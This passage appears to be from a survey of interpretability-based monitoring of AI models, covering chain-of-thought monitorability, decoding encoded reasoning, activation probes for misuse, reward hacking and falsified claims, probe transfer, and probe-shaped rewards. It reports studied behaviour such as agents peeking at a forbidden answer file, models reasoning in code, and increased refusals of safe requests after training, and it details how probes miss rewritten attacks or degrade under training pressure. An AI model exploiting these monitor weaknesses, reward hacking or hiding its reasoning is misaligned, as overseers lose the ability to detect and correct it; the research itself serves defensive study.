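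Korbak and colleagues call monitorability fragile because ordinary development could reduce it. Rewards for outcomes alone might lead models to use shorthand that people can't follow, and rewards for acceptable-looking reasoning might make the text less faithful to the model's actual reasoning. Some new architectures reason in activations instead of in text. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability and consider it when they decide how to train and release models.

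OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, reports reduced monitorability. According to the company's text on safety cases from the same month, automated graders do not have access to the chain of thought. A grader without that access can't reward the reasoning for looking acceptable. This removes one of the pressures that Korbak and colleagues describe, but rewards for outcomes can still change how the model writes its reasoning.

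### Decoding reasoning from activations

If a model's written reasoning becomes unreadable, its activations may still reveal what the text means. To test this, Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, a simple code that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Ohio" becomes "Buvb". The model still answered in English. Each of the 50 test questions required two intermediate steps. For example, to name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, the model had to identify the woman and then the state. The encoded reasoning contained the correct person in 73.5% of cases and the correct state in 83.7%.

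Fang and Marks decoded the reasoning with the logit lens. A language model normally converts the residual stream into scores for the next token only after its last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, which shows what token the model would produce if it stopped there. In the later middle layers, and most clearly at layer 58, the highest-scoring token was often the English word that the model was about to finish writing in code.

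They turned this into readable text in three steps.

1. The logit lens produces an English token at each position, and the program drops repeated words.
2. A small language model rewrites the resulting list of words as a paragraph.
3. A larger model compares the paragraph with the true reasoning and grades the match.

Only the grader had access to the true reasoning. The best version kept only the tokens that scored high at layer 58 and recovered much of the reasoning. A paraphraser can make scattered words sound more coherent than they were, so it was important that Fang and Marks also graded pairs of unrelated transcripts for comparison.

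The test was favourable because the model had originally reasoned in English, and brief fine-tuning may have left its middle layers largely unchanged. Fang and Marks point out that a code that develops during reinforcement learning could be more complex and might not correspond to English word for word.

### Activations translated into words

A natural language autoencoder uses two language models to describe an activation in sentences. The verbalizer writes a description of the activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor do this accurately, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

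*VERS* uses a small autoencoder trained on layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B. To measure how much of an activation survives the translation, it scales each activation to length 1, giving u, and does the same to the rebuilt version, giving û. With ū as the average of all the u, the fraction of variance explained is

FVE = 1 − Σ ‖û − u‖² / Σ ‖u − ū‖²

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The autoencoder scored 0.63 on web and chat text but only 0.30 on reasoning. Because it was trained on web and chat text, its descriptions lose more information on chains of thought, which people would most want to use them to check.

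Another way to validate descriptions is to compare them with what the model writes next. Just before a paragraph that began with "Wait", 43.6% of the descriptions contained that word, compared with 1.7% before an ordinary paragraph.

The *VERS* experiments also tested descriptions by intervention. The last part of a description predicts the next words, and the experimenter replaced it with a standard sentence predicting either doubt or a normal continuation. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations. The experimenter then scaled the difference between these activations to a fixed small size and added it to the model's own activation. The table shows how often the next paragraph began with doubt.

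| Change to the activation | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a "Wait" paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random, same size | 6.5% | 94.1% |

The edits had the intended effects, and random changes of the same size did not. This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into activations that influence the model as the words imply. The result is weaker evidence that the original descriptions were right, because the inserted sentences were standard and the experimenter did not test whether they would have worked without the rest of the description.

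A description can be wrong in its details even when its general meaning is right. In one example, the model had just noticed a contradiction in its solution, and the description correctly mentioned this but quoted a sentence the model had never written. Good reconstruction doesn't rule out such inventions, because the reward depends on whether the reconstructor can use the words, not on whether they are true. The two models could also come to use certain phrases as a private code, much as a concept variable can leak information that its name doesn't cover.

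Descriptions of activations may also add little to the text that people can already read. The *VERS* experiments compared the 1.7-billion-parameter model with two larger ones at points where they had processed the same text but differed in how likely they were to express doubt next. Differences between the descriptions correlated positively but weakly with differences in these likelihoods (0.07 to 0.19). The descriptions mostly reflected the text the models had processed and contained little about how each would continue.

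## Probes that monitor a deployed agent

A deployed agent can produce thousands of tokens in one run, too many for people to check a description of each activation. Operators can instead use a probe that scores the activations for one fixed behavior, such as helping with a cyber attack or cheating on the task. The model has already computed the activations, so a linear probe needs very little computing beyond what it takes to capture them. Turning the scores into a useful alarm is harder, because developers have to choose a layer, combine the scores of many tokens, set a threshold and decide what an alarm should trigger.

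### From labelled runs to a single score

The developer starts with labelled runs. For example, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a probe trained on runs that the environment's own checking program had labelled as cheating or honest. The developer trains a probe on each layer and keeps the layer whose probe best separates the two labels on other runs. A common measure of separation is the AUC (or AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The developer then needs to test the chosen probe on runs not used for training or for choosing the layer, because the best score among many layers may be partly luck.

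For a token t with activations x_t, a linear probe computes the score

z_t = w · x_t + b

where w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. A higher score means more suspicion. The label usually applies to the whole run, so the developer has to pool the token scores into a single score s. The two simplest ways are

mean pooling: s = (z_1 + … + z_n) / n

maximum pooling: s = max(z_1, …, z_n)

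In this invented example, the monitor raises an alarm when the pooled score exceeds 2.5. The last column shows the highest mean score among all pairs of neighbouring tokens.

| Text | Token scores | Mean | Maximum | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attack | 0, 4, 5, 3 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Same attack, then harmless text | 0, 4, 5, 3, −2, −2, −2, −2 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Harmless text with one alarming word | −2, −1, 5, −2, −2, −2, −2, −2 | −1 | 5 | 2 |

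Mean pooling misses the attack once harmless text follows it. Maximum pooling catches both attacks but also raises a false alarm because of a single word. Averaging over neighbours before taking the maximum gives the right answer in all three cases.

### What happens after a flag

Lowering a probe's threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The number of false alarms an operator can accept depends on what an alarm triggers, such as stopping the run, calling in a person, or passing the text to a slower, more accurate classifier.

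*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange. If it flags one, a second stage combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier and decides whether to refuse. A false alarm from the first probe therefore uses some extra computing but does not by itself block the user.

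The first probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, but its training labels cover whole exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over a sliding window of recent tokens so that one odd token cannot trigger a flag. In training, they also give the most weight to the tokens that matter most for the label, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless even if the conversation later turns dangerous.

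In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version of the defence. It needed less than a fortieth of the compute required to run one large classifier on every exchange. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found no single method of attack that got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

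Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) show the effect of pooling on long inputs most clearly in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyber attacks in the inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is difficult because such requests closely resemble ordinary questions about security and code. The probes read the residual stream halfway through the network. Almost all of the 3,175 training examples were short, but some test inputs, built by adding whole code repositories to a request, were close to a million tokens long.

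Besides linear probes, Kramár and colleagues tested attention probes, which pass each activation through a small network and learn how much weight each token should get. A rolling version computes the weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest result. The researchers set each threshold on separate validation data by minimising a weighted error, with a weight of 5 for a missed attack, 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question, and 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic.

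| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Weighted error over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, switched to maximum pooling after training | 0.0% | 43.97% | 21.93% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
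| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the input | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The ordinary attention probe fails on long inputs because its weights have to sum to 1. If a harmful token gets 3,000 times the weight of a harmless one, it has 75% of the total weight among 1,000 harmless tokens but only 0.3% among 900,000. Training on long inputs solved this but made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling probe did nearly as well after training on short inputs alone.

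Kramár and colleagues estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor. Which is more accurate depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. With the weights above, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than any probe, although the paper states that one probe outperformed all the language models. When missed attacks counted 1 instead of 5, the rolling probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 1.32% for Flash. The best results came from using the probe alone when its score was very low or very high and sending the other inputs to Flash. With about 8% of inputs sent to Flash, this combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, though the error bars are wide.

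Attackers could still evade all the monitors. The rolling probe missed 42.46% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as part of a story, and Flash missed 20.65%. They missed 26.25% and 13.51%, respectively, of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation.

Google DeepMind has since deployed probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues state that these findings informed the deployment. They studied only inputs and did not test whether a probe can flag a run partway through, so their results concern users' requests more than an agent's decisions during a run.

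### False alarms from single words, and where to read

Biologists and chemists use many of the words that appear in requests for weapons. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that probes often raised false alarms over these words, even after training on plenty of harmless scientific text. Their probe averages scores over windows of 16 tokens and takes the mean of the eight highest windows, so one alarming word is usually not enough to push the result above the threshold. They also penalise uneven scores on harmless text during training. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their probe detected 35.55% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes.

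He and colleagues also found that probes on the output of each layer's attention or feed-forward (MLP) parts consistently did better than probes on the residual stream, which most earlier monitors use. Attention outputs worked best for biology and MLP outputs for chemistry. One possible reason for the overall advantage is that the residual stream adds up the results of all the layers so far, while the output of one part contains only what that part has just computed. The comparison used open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and mainly covered conversations about weapons, so the results may not hold for agents that use tools.

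### Detecting reward hacking during generation

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by filling an answer with keywords the grader looks for. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tried to detect it while a model was still writing.

To produce models that reward hack, the researchers trained adapters for three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. The researchers trained the control adapter on ordinary instructions and the hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a published collection of reward hacking examples. They trained four more on mixtures with 5, 10, 50 or 90% hacking examples. The appendix names GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm,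 as the training method, but the paper describes no reward function. The models learned from data chosen to teach hacking, so an agent that discovers a flaw in its reward for itself might represent hacking differently.

The monitor reads the last four layers through sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation h as a list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. In the usual form,

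f = ReLU(E h + c)

ĥ = D f + d

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i|

E, D, c and d are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The first part of the loss penalizes errors in rebuilding the activation, and the second keeps the list sparse. For example, the activation (3, 3) could be built from 3 units of a feature along (1, 0) and 3 units of one along (0, 1), for a penalty of 6λ. With a single feature along the diagonal, it would take about 4.2 units, for a penalty of about 4.2λ. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn a separate feature for each pattern that occurs often, and these features are often easier to interpret than the original numbers. Wilhelm and colleagues used 8,000 features per layer.

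For each layer, they compressed the features further and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the hack adapter's tokens from the control adapter's. The monitor averages the classifiers' probabilities over all reasoning tokens and the four layers, and flags the run if the average is at least 0.5. If the model writes no reasoning, the monitor uses the answer tokens instead.

The monitor's training did not include the mixed adapters. On their direct answers, its flags matched the judgments of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.95. During the reasoning, the monitor's score was highest near the start and then fell in Llama, while in Qwen it rose towards the end.

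These results are weaker evidence of early detection than they look. Every token from the hack adapter counted as hacking in training, including tokens that any honest answer would contain. The classifier may therefore partly detect which adapter is running, so a high score near the start does not necessarily mean that the model has begun to cheat. The final decision also uses the average over the whole reasoning, so it comes after the reasoning is complete but before the answer. To stop an agent earlier, the developers would need a threshold for partial runs and a test of how often it raises false alarms.

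### Rare misconduct and many false alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if misconduct is rare. If 100 of a million runs are bad, a monitor that detects 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones will flag about 95 bad runs and 10,000 good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad runs | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 good runs | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, or fewer than 1 in 100. A second monitor with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged runs, would leave about 90 correct flags and 100 false ones if the two monitors' errors were unrelated. But a harmless run that sounds dangerous may well trigger both.

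A high AUC is weak evidence that a probe performs well at such low false-alarm rates. If 6 of 100 good runs score higher than every bad run, and the other 94 score lower than every bad run, the AUC is 0.94. But an operator who can accept only 5 false alarms has to set the threshold above every bad run's score and will catch none of the bad runs.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe on an agent that had just read a tool result containing planted instructions. The probe had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. Each test case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. The probe's AUC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which an attempt went wrong. Gao had required at least 40 such cases and therefore treats the result as provisional. On two other datasets, monitors that combined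 activations with visible text detected 64% and 72% at the same intended false-alarm rate.

Agents add a further difficulty because a monitor may check them many times in one task. If it wrongly flags a single check with probability p, and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% for 10 checks and 64% for 20. If the 1% false alarm rate in the example above applied to each of 20 steps instead of to the whole run, about 182,000 runs would raise false alarms instead of 9,999.

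Developers also need enough safe cases to set the threshold. Gao calculates that they need at least 59 independent safe cases to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. The same formula gives 299 for a rate of 1%. One of Gao's tests had only 23 such cases, so the system set no threshold.

Other studies of agents show a similar gap. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims had an AUC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the runs with falsification when false alarms were limited to 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the limit was 1%. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes for sabotage outperformed every text monitor that saw only the agent's actions, at a fraction of the cost, but names false positives as a possible obstacle to realistic use.

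### Whether a probe survives a model update

Developers replace models often, and retraining every probe takes labelled examples and time. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether old probes work on new models. For each of four base models, Tsatsos trained a probe to detect harmful requests and applied it unchanged to two successors, the developer's chat model and a model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

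On XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests use the same alarming words, the AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, not used to train the probes, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. These changes were small even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, and the size of the turn did not predict how well a probe would transfer. A probe's score depends only on the part of an activation that lies along w, so large changes in other directions can leave its AUC nearly unchanged.

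The thresholds were less reliable than the AUCs. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful on the base models, and 38 to 68% on the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. A probe can therefore rank prompts about as well after an update as before, but raise more false alarms. Thresholds also did not carry over between sets of prompts. The threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in the second set.

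Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, offer a theoretical reason why transfer is possible. They prove that if two models give the same output scores for every input, then under certain conditions their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map, h′ = M h. A probe with weights w on the old model then has an exact counterpart on the new one:

w′ = (Mᵀ)⁻¹ w, so that w′ · h′ = w · h

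If the scores are only approximately equal, the activations still approximately match after such a map is applied, although they may look quite different without it. Lee and Kondor used a related method to move safety probes from a Qwen model to a Mistral model without labels for the Mistral model. But further reinforcement learning is usually meant to change what an agent does, and the larger the change, the less this argument applies.

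Neither study settles what happens to a probe when an agent goes through more reinforcement learning. Tsatsos tested three or more checkpoints trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone, and the AUC changed by at most 0.002. But the activations had hardly changed from the base model's, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, where 1 means the same direction. Tsatsos left these checkpoints out of the main study because they could not show whether a probe still works after a model changes. Until someone tests models that reinforcement learning has changed substantially, operators should check both the AUC and the false-alarm rate on labelled runs after every update. Training a model on the probe's scores is a harsher test, because the training favours changes to exactly what the probe reads.

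### What an alarm leaves out

An alarm means that a run's activations resemble those of runs with a certain label. Suppose a probe for reward hacking flags a coding agent that has just edited a test file. The agent may have worked out that the edit would raise its reward, or it may have misread its instructions and thought the test was the faulty code. The probe could give both runs the same score, although an operator would respond to them differently. The probe's scores for individual tokens can help people find the most suspicious part of a long transcript, but they do not show why the agent acted as it did.

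The probe may also respond to the topic instead of the agent's purpose. On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, well above the 0.73 of a classifier that saw only the text. On the second set of prompts, the probes' AUCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier's fell to 0.64. The probes were therefore partly detecting that a prompt sounded harmful.

A probe can work without access to the agent's own activations. The agents in the *AgentDecept* test ran on Gemini, but the probe read activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the transcripts afterwards. The AUC of 0.979 shows that such a monitor can separate falsified runs from honest ones, but it is not direct evidence of how Gemini chose its actions. A probe on Gemini's own activations could provide such evidence, but only if changing the activations it reads also changed what the agent does.

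## Readouts used during training

Besides setting alarms on deployed agents, developers can read a policy during training, when they can still change the data or the reward. They use some of these readouts only to monitor training, but make others part of the reward, which also changes the policy.

### Measuring complexity as the agent learns

Developers usually track training with a reward curve, which plots the average reward against the number of updates. When the curve is flat, the policy may have stopped changing, or the network may still be changing how it computes the same actions. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) looks for such changes in an agent that moves a mouse over an 11-by-11 grid to a piece of cheese. The sooner the mouse arrives, the larger the reward. In 40% of training episodes the cheese is in the top-left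 corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere.

Training usually goes through three phases. At first the mouse moves up or left at random, whatever the picture shows. Then it learns to head for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if that adds no steps. Finally it takes a shortest route to the cheese from every position. Regret, the gap between the best possible average return and the policy's average return, falls sharply between phases and stays roughly constant within them.

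The same group had already tracked the network's complexity through these phases. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, found that when regret drops, a measure called the local learning coefficient goes up. To estimate it, a program samples many slightly altered copies of the network, mostly ones with low regret, and computes

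complexity ≈ nβ × (average regret of the copies − regret of the original)

The number nβ sets how strongly the sampling favours low regret. If small changes to the weights increase regret a lot, many weights must have precise values, and the coefficient is high. The program can also measure the complexity of a single layer by altering only that layer's weights.

A susceptibility is the rate at which a layer's complexity would change if training included more episodes from a particular starting position. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Inference*, developed the idea for language models, where the change might be a little more legal text in the training data. Researchers can estimate it from the altered copies without retraining the network:

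susceptibility = −Cov(rise in regret, regret from this start − average regret)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together. In this invented example, there are three altered copies and two starting positions:

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in regret | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | |
| Start A, regret above average | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.007 |
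| Start B, regret above average | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.007 |

Start A does worst in copy 3, where overall regret also rises most. More episodes from A would make copies like this one rarer in the sample, so the average rise in regret would fall, and so would the layer's complexity. More episodes from B would have the opposite effect.

### What the reward curve did not show

In the first phase the mouse ignores the picture, but the susceptibilities already distinguished starts where it can reach the cheese from most starts where it cannot. Among the starts where it cannot, two small groups had susceptibilities about four times as large as the rest. In one group, the cheese is just to the right of the top-left corner and the mouse is on the left edge. In the other, the cheese is just below the corner and the mouse is on the top edge. Elliott and colleagues suspected that these starts help the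 network reach the final phase, so they removed both groups from training.

| Starts removed | Final phase by step 5,000 | Final phase by the end |
|---|---|---|
| None (105 runs) | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| The two groups (100 runs) | 18.0% | 67.0% |
| Mirror-image starts near the opposite corner (100 runs) | 37.0% | 89.0% |

The starts clearly mattered, though nothing in the policy's behaviour had distinguished them from other starts. They may have mattered because a mouse that runs to the corner from one of them ends up one square from the cheese, so a single stray step earns the reward. The mirror-image starts lack this advantage, so the control does not rule out this explanation.

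At the beginning of the final phase, the mouse did about equally well from every starting position, but the susceptibilities formed two clusters. One contained the positions to the right of the cheese, below it, or both, which the corner-seeking policy had already handled. More episodes from these positions would have simplified the network, while more from the other positions would have made it more complex. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network kept a simple procedure for the easy positions and added a more complex one for the rest. As training continued, the clusters moved together, and the spread of the susceptibilities shrank about sevenfold on average across ten runs. The network's complexity also fell, although the policy hardly changed.

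The network can also treat directions differently even when the task favors none of them. When the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere, one or two of the four directions still stood out in 80 of 101 runs. The network's random initial weights mostly determined which ones.

As another check on these results, the researchers tried to steer the mouse away from the cheese. They recorded activations with the cheese on one side of the mouse and then on the other, and added increasing multiples of the difference until the mouse stopped heading for the cheese. In the last layer before the output, the directions that stood out needed a larger multiple in 76% of 79 runs, but in the first block of layers they needed a slightly smaller one on average.

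The two measures later gave different results. By the end of training, directions stood out in the susceptibilities in only 2 of 97 runs, but the same directions were still harder to steer away from. In another set of runs, some agents skipped the corner-seeking phase. These agents showed a larger difference between directions when steered, whereas a difference left over from that phase should have been smaller. Susceptibilities therefore detect a real difference inside the network but miss part of it, and the origin of that difference remains unclear.

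The method also depends on a small, predictable environment, where a program can compute the regret of every altered copy exactly. Elliott and colleagues expect that larger agents would need a substitute for regret that is easier to compute. A susceptibility describes how a layer's complexity depends on a kind of situation, so it cannot explain an individual move.

### Fitting rules to successive versions of a policy

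*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) follows training by describing the agent's behaviour in logical rules. Unlike the probes that Bush and colleagues trained on successive copies of the Sokoban agent, these rules come from recorded situations and actions, so they describe what the policy does and not how it computes its actions.

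People first choose a vocabulary for the rules. In a simulated warehouse where two robots deliver marked shelves, the vocabulary includes terms for what a robot is carrying and for the direction and distance of the nearest marked shelf. A program called ILASP then searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the recorded actions. One rule it found moves a robot forward if the robot is carrying nothing and a marked shelf is at most one square to the north.

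The activation rate measures how well the rules match an action a:

activation rate = (times the agent took a and the rules recommended a) / (times the agent took a)

If a robot picks up 50 shelves and the rules recommend it in 20 of those cases, the rate is 40%. Over ten training runs in the warehouse, the rate for all actions together rose from about 8% to almost 30%. Most of the increase came from the action that picks up or puts down a shelf, while the rates for moving and turning stayed nearly constant. The reward counts only deliveries, so the reward curve could not show this difference between actions. Veronese and colleagues point out that a robot can replace one right turn with three left turns, but has no substitute for picking up a shelf.

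A rate of almost 30% means that the rules still failed to account for about 70% of the actions. The rate can't show whether they failed because the policy was irregular or because the vocabulary lacked a necessary term. It also ignores cases where the rules recommend an action that the agent does not take, so a rule that always recommended picking up a shelf would score 100% for that action. ILASP makes such rules less likely by treating the actions not taken as ones the rules should exclude.

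To compare two sets of rules, Veronese and colleagues apply both to the same situation:

distance = 1 − (actions that both recommend) / (actions that at least one recommends)

If one set recommends "left" and the other recommends "left" and "forward", the distance is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The two robots' rules grew more alike during training for every action except turning right. In a second game, two agents guarded a goal against an opponent. The guards had the same task, but their rules differed from each other nearly as much as from the opponent's, probably because each guard covered a different place.

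These distances kept changing after the reward curve had levelled off. The policies may still have been developing, but some of the change may come from the rule fitting, since the rules for each version of the policy are fitted to different recordings. Fitting rules to two separate sets of recordings from the same version would show how large that effect is.

### Subtracting a probe score from the reward

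Suppose a probe shows that a policy is increasingly cheating. The developer can build the probe's score into the reward, so that cheating pays less. For a run with task reward r and probe score s, the shaped reward is

r′ = r − λs

where λ sets how much the score counts. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested several versions of this method. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, which has an interest in showing that such training works.

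The versions differ in which network the probe reads and in how the score affects the weights.

| Scorer | Activations the probe reads | What training can change directly |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | The policy's own, with its latest weights | Which runs the policy produces |
| Frozen model | Those of a second model with fixed weights | Which runs the policy produces |
| Current policy, with gradients through the score | The policy's own, with its latest weights | Which runs it produces, and the score of a given run |

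Training adjusts weights by following a gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect a quantity. For the average score, the gradient has two parts:

average of [s × gradient of log P(run)] + average of [gradient of s]

When training penalises a score s computed from the policy's activations, the gradient of the expected score has two parts. The first changes P(run), the probability that the policy produces a particular run, and makes high-scoring runs less likely, as an ordinary reward would. The second uses the gradient of s to change the policy's activations so that the same text gets a lower score, which can happen without any improvement in behaviour.

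If the score s is used only as a reward, developers leave out its gradient. The probe's readings can still drift if it runs on the current policy, because the policy's weights change with every update. A frozen scorer avoids this drift but requires a second model to process every run.

### Countdown with a forbidden file

Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, on a number puzzle called Countdown. The agent opens a file with several numbers and has to combine them to reach a target. Its instructions give only a range that contains the target. Another file contains the target itself, but the agent must not open it. A solution on attempt n earns

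r = 0.8 + 0.2 / n

and failure earns nothing. Opening the forbidden file, which the researchers call peeking, makes it much easier to succeed on the first attempt.

The probe is a direction in the activations of layer 19. In one version, the researchers trained it on the original model's runs to distinguish forbidden from permitted tool calls, using the activations at the marker that opens each call. In another, they subtracted the average activation on honest solutions to programming tasks from the average on cheating ones. Each run gets the score of its highest-scoring token. The researchers rescale these scores within each group of 32 runs so that an average run scores 0.

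The training algorithm, GRPO, reinforces runs that earn more than others in their group. In this invented example with λ = 0.4, the probe score reverses the ranking of two successful runs:

| Run | Attempts | Task reward | Probe score | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the forbidden file | 1 | 1.0 | +1.5 | 0.4 |
| Does not open it | 2 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 1.1 |

The weight λ shrinks in groups whose task rewards vary little. If all 32 runs in a group received the same reward, λ would be zero and the probe would have no influence on that group.

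With the task reward alone, the share of episodes in which the policy peeked rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions fell to zero. Using a random direction in place of the probe did not change this. All the shaped policies largely stopped peeking within about ten updates, and by the end they solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without peeking. The researchers also tried removing every episode with peeking from the data before each update, but this worked in only one of three training runs. The other results are averages over three training runs.

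"Honest" here means only that the agent did not open the file. The target was always the lowest number in the range, which the instructions did not mention. An agent could earn the full reward by noticing this pattern, which may explain some of the high honest score. Peeking is easy to detect from the agent's commands, so the researchers could verify the result. A developer would have more need of a probe for misconduct that leaves no such record.

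The three scorers affected the probe's accuracy differently. The researchers fed held-out runs by the original model to the trained policies and applied the original probe to the policies' activations. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on forbidden calls and the accuracy on permitted calls, so guessing gives 0.5. It fell from 0.98 to 0.57 by update 150 when gradients passed through the score, but stayed at 0.87 to 0.90 with the other two scorers. A new linear probe trained on the changed activations reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

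These test runs came from the original model, so they do not show how well either probe would detect peeking in runs written by the trained policy. The text before a forbidden call may also mention the file. A comparison with a text-only probe would show how much the activations add to detection.

### The same policies on chess puzzles

Fel and colleagues then gave the trained policies 512 chess puzzles with a forbidden file that contained the best move. None of the policies had trained on chess.

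| Training on Countdown | Peeked | Solved without peeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Task reward only | 99% | 1% |
| Shaped, scored on the policy's own activations | At most 0.4% | 48 to 60% |
| Shaped, scored on a frozen model | At most 0.4% | 71% |

Both habits transferred. Less peeking does not fully explain the higher rate of honest solutions. The original model did not peek in 70% of attempts and solved 26% of all puzzles without peeking, so it succeeded in about 37% of the attempts where it did not peek. The shaped policies did better than that. However, the chess task closely resembles Countdown, since both have a forbidden file with the answer. The transfer shows that the policies learned something broader than avoiding one file name, but it does not show that they would avoid other kinds of cheating.

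The frozen scorer gave the best result on chess, but it was also a different and larger model, Qwen3.6-35B. Its advantage could come from its fixed weights, its size, or activations better suited to scoring.

### Using the probe score as the whole reward

In a further experiment, the researchers trained two language models to give fewer harmful answers, using the probe score as the only reward and a separate penalty for straying too far from a reference model. The models were Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct altered to stop it refusing requests. The scorer was a frozen copy of each model from before training, and its direction was the difference between the average activations on harmful and safe answers.

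Fel and colleagues compared this with Libon and colleagues' earlier method, which lets gradients pass through the probe and retrains the probe after every update. They also included a method that uses no activations, in which a program that rates harmful text chooses the preferred answers for training. The table gives results on prompts that they did not use to choose the best version of each model. The harm rating runs from 0 to 1.

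| Model and training | Harm rating | Safe prompts answered | Original probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.73 | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, text ratings | 0.38 | 91% | 0.86 |
| Mistral, gradients through the probe | 0.21 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, frozen scorer | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama, before training | 0.72 | 89% | 0.87 |
| Llama, text ratings | 0.52 | 90% | 0.87 |
| Llama, gradients through the probe | 0.30 | 86% | 0.52 |
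| Llama, frozen scorer | 0.03 | 81% | 0.85 |

Training with the frozen scorer nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the models also refused more safe requests. Mistral refused a third of them, up from 9% before training. Fel and colleagues describe the increase as a few more refusals, which fits Llama better than Mistral. They only chose versions that answered at least 80% of another set of safe prompts, and Mistral barely met this minimum, so the low harm rating partly reflects how much refusal they were willing to accept.

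Further runs linked the probe's decline to the gradients through its score. When the researchers used the same probe only as a reward, its AUC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86. They also took a method that trains the policy through a frozen scorer and added a loss with gradients through the original probe, which lowered Mistral's AUC from 0.82 to 0.67 and Llama's from 0.84 to 0.74.

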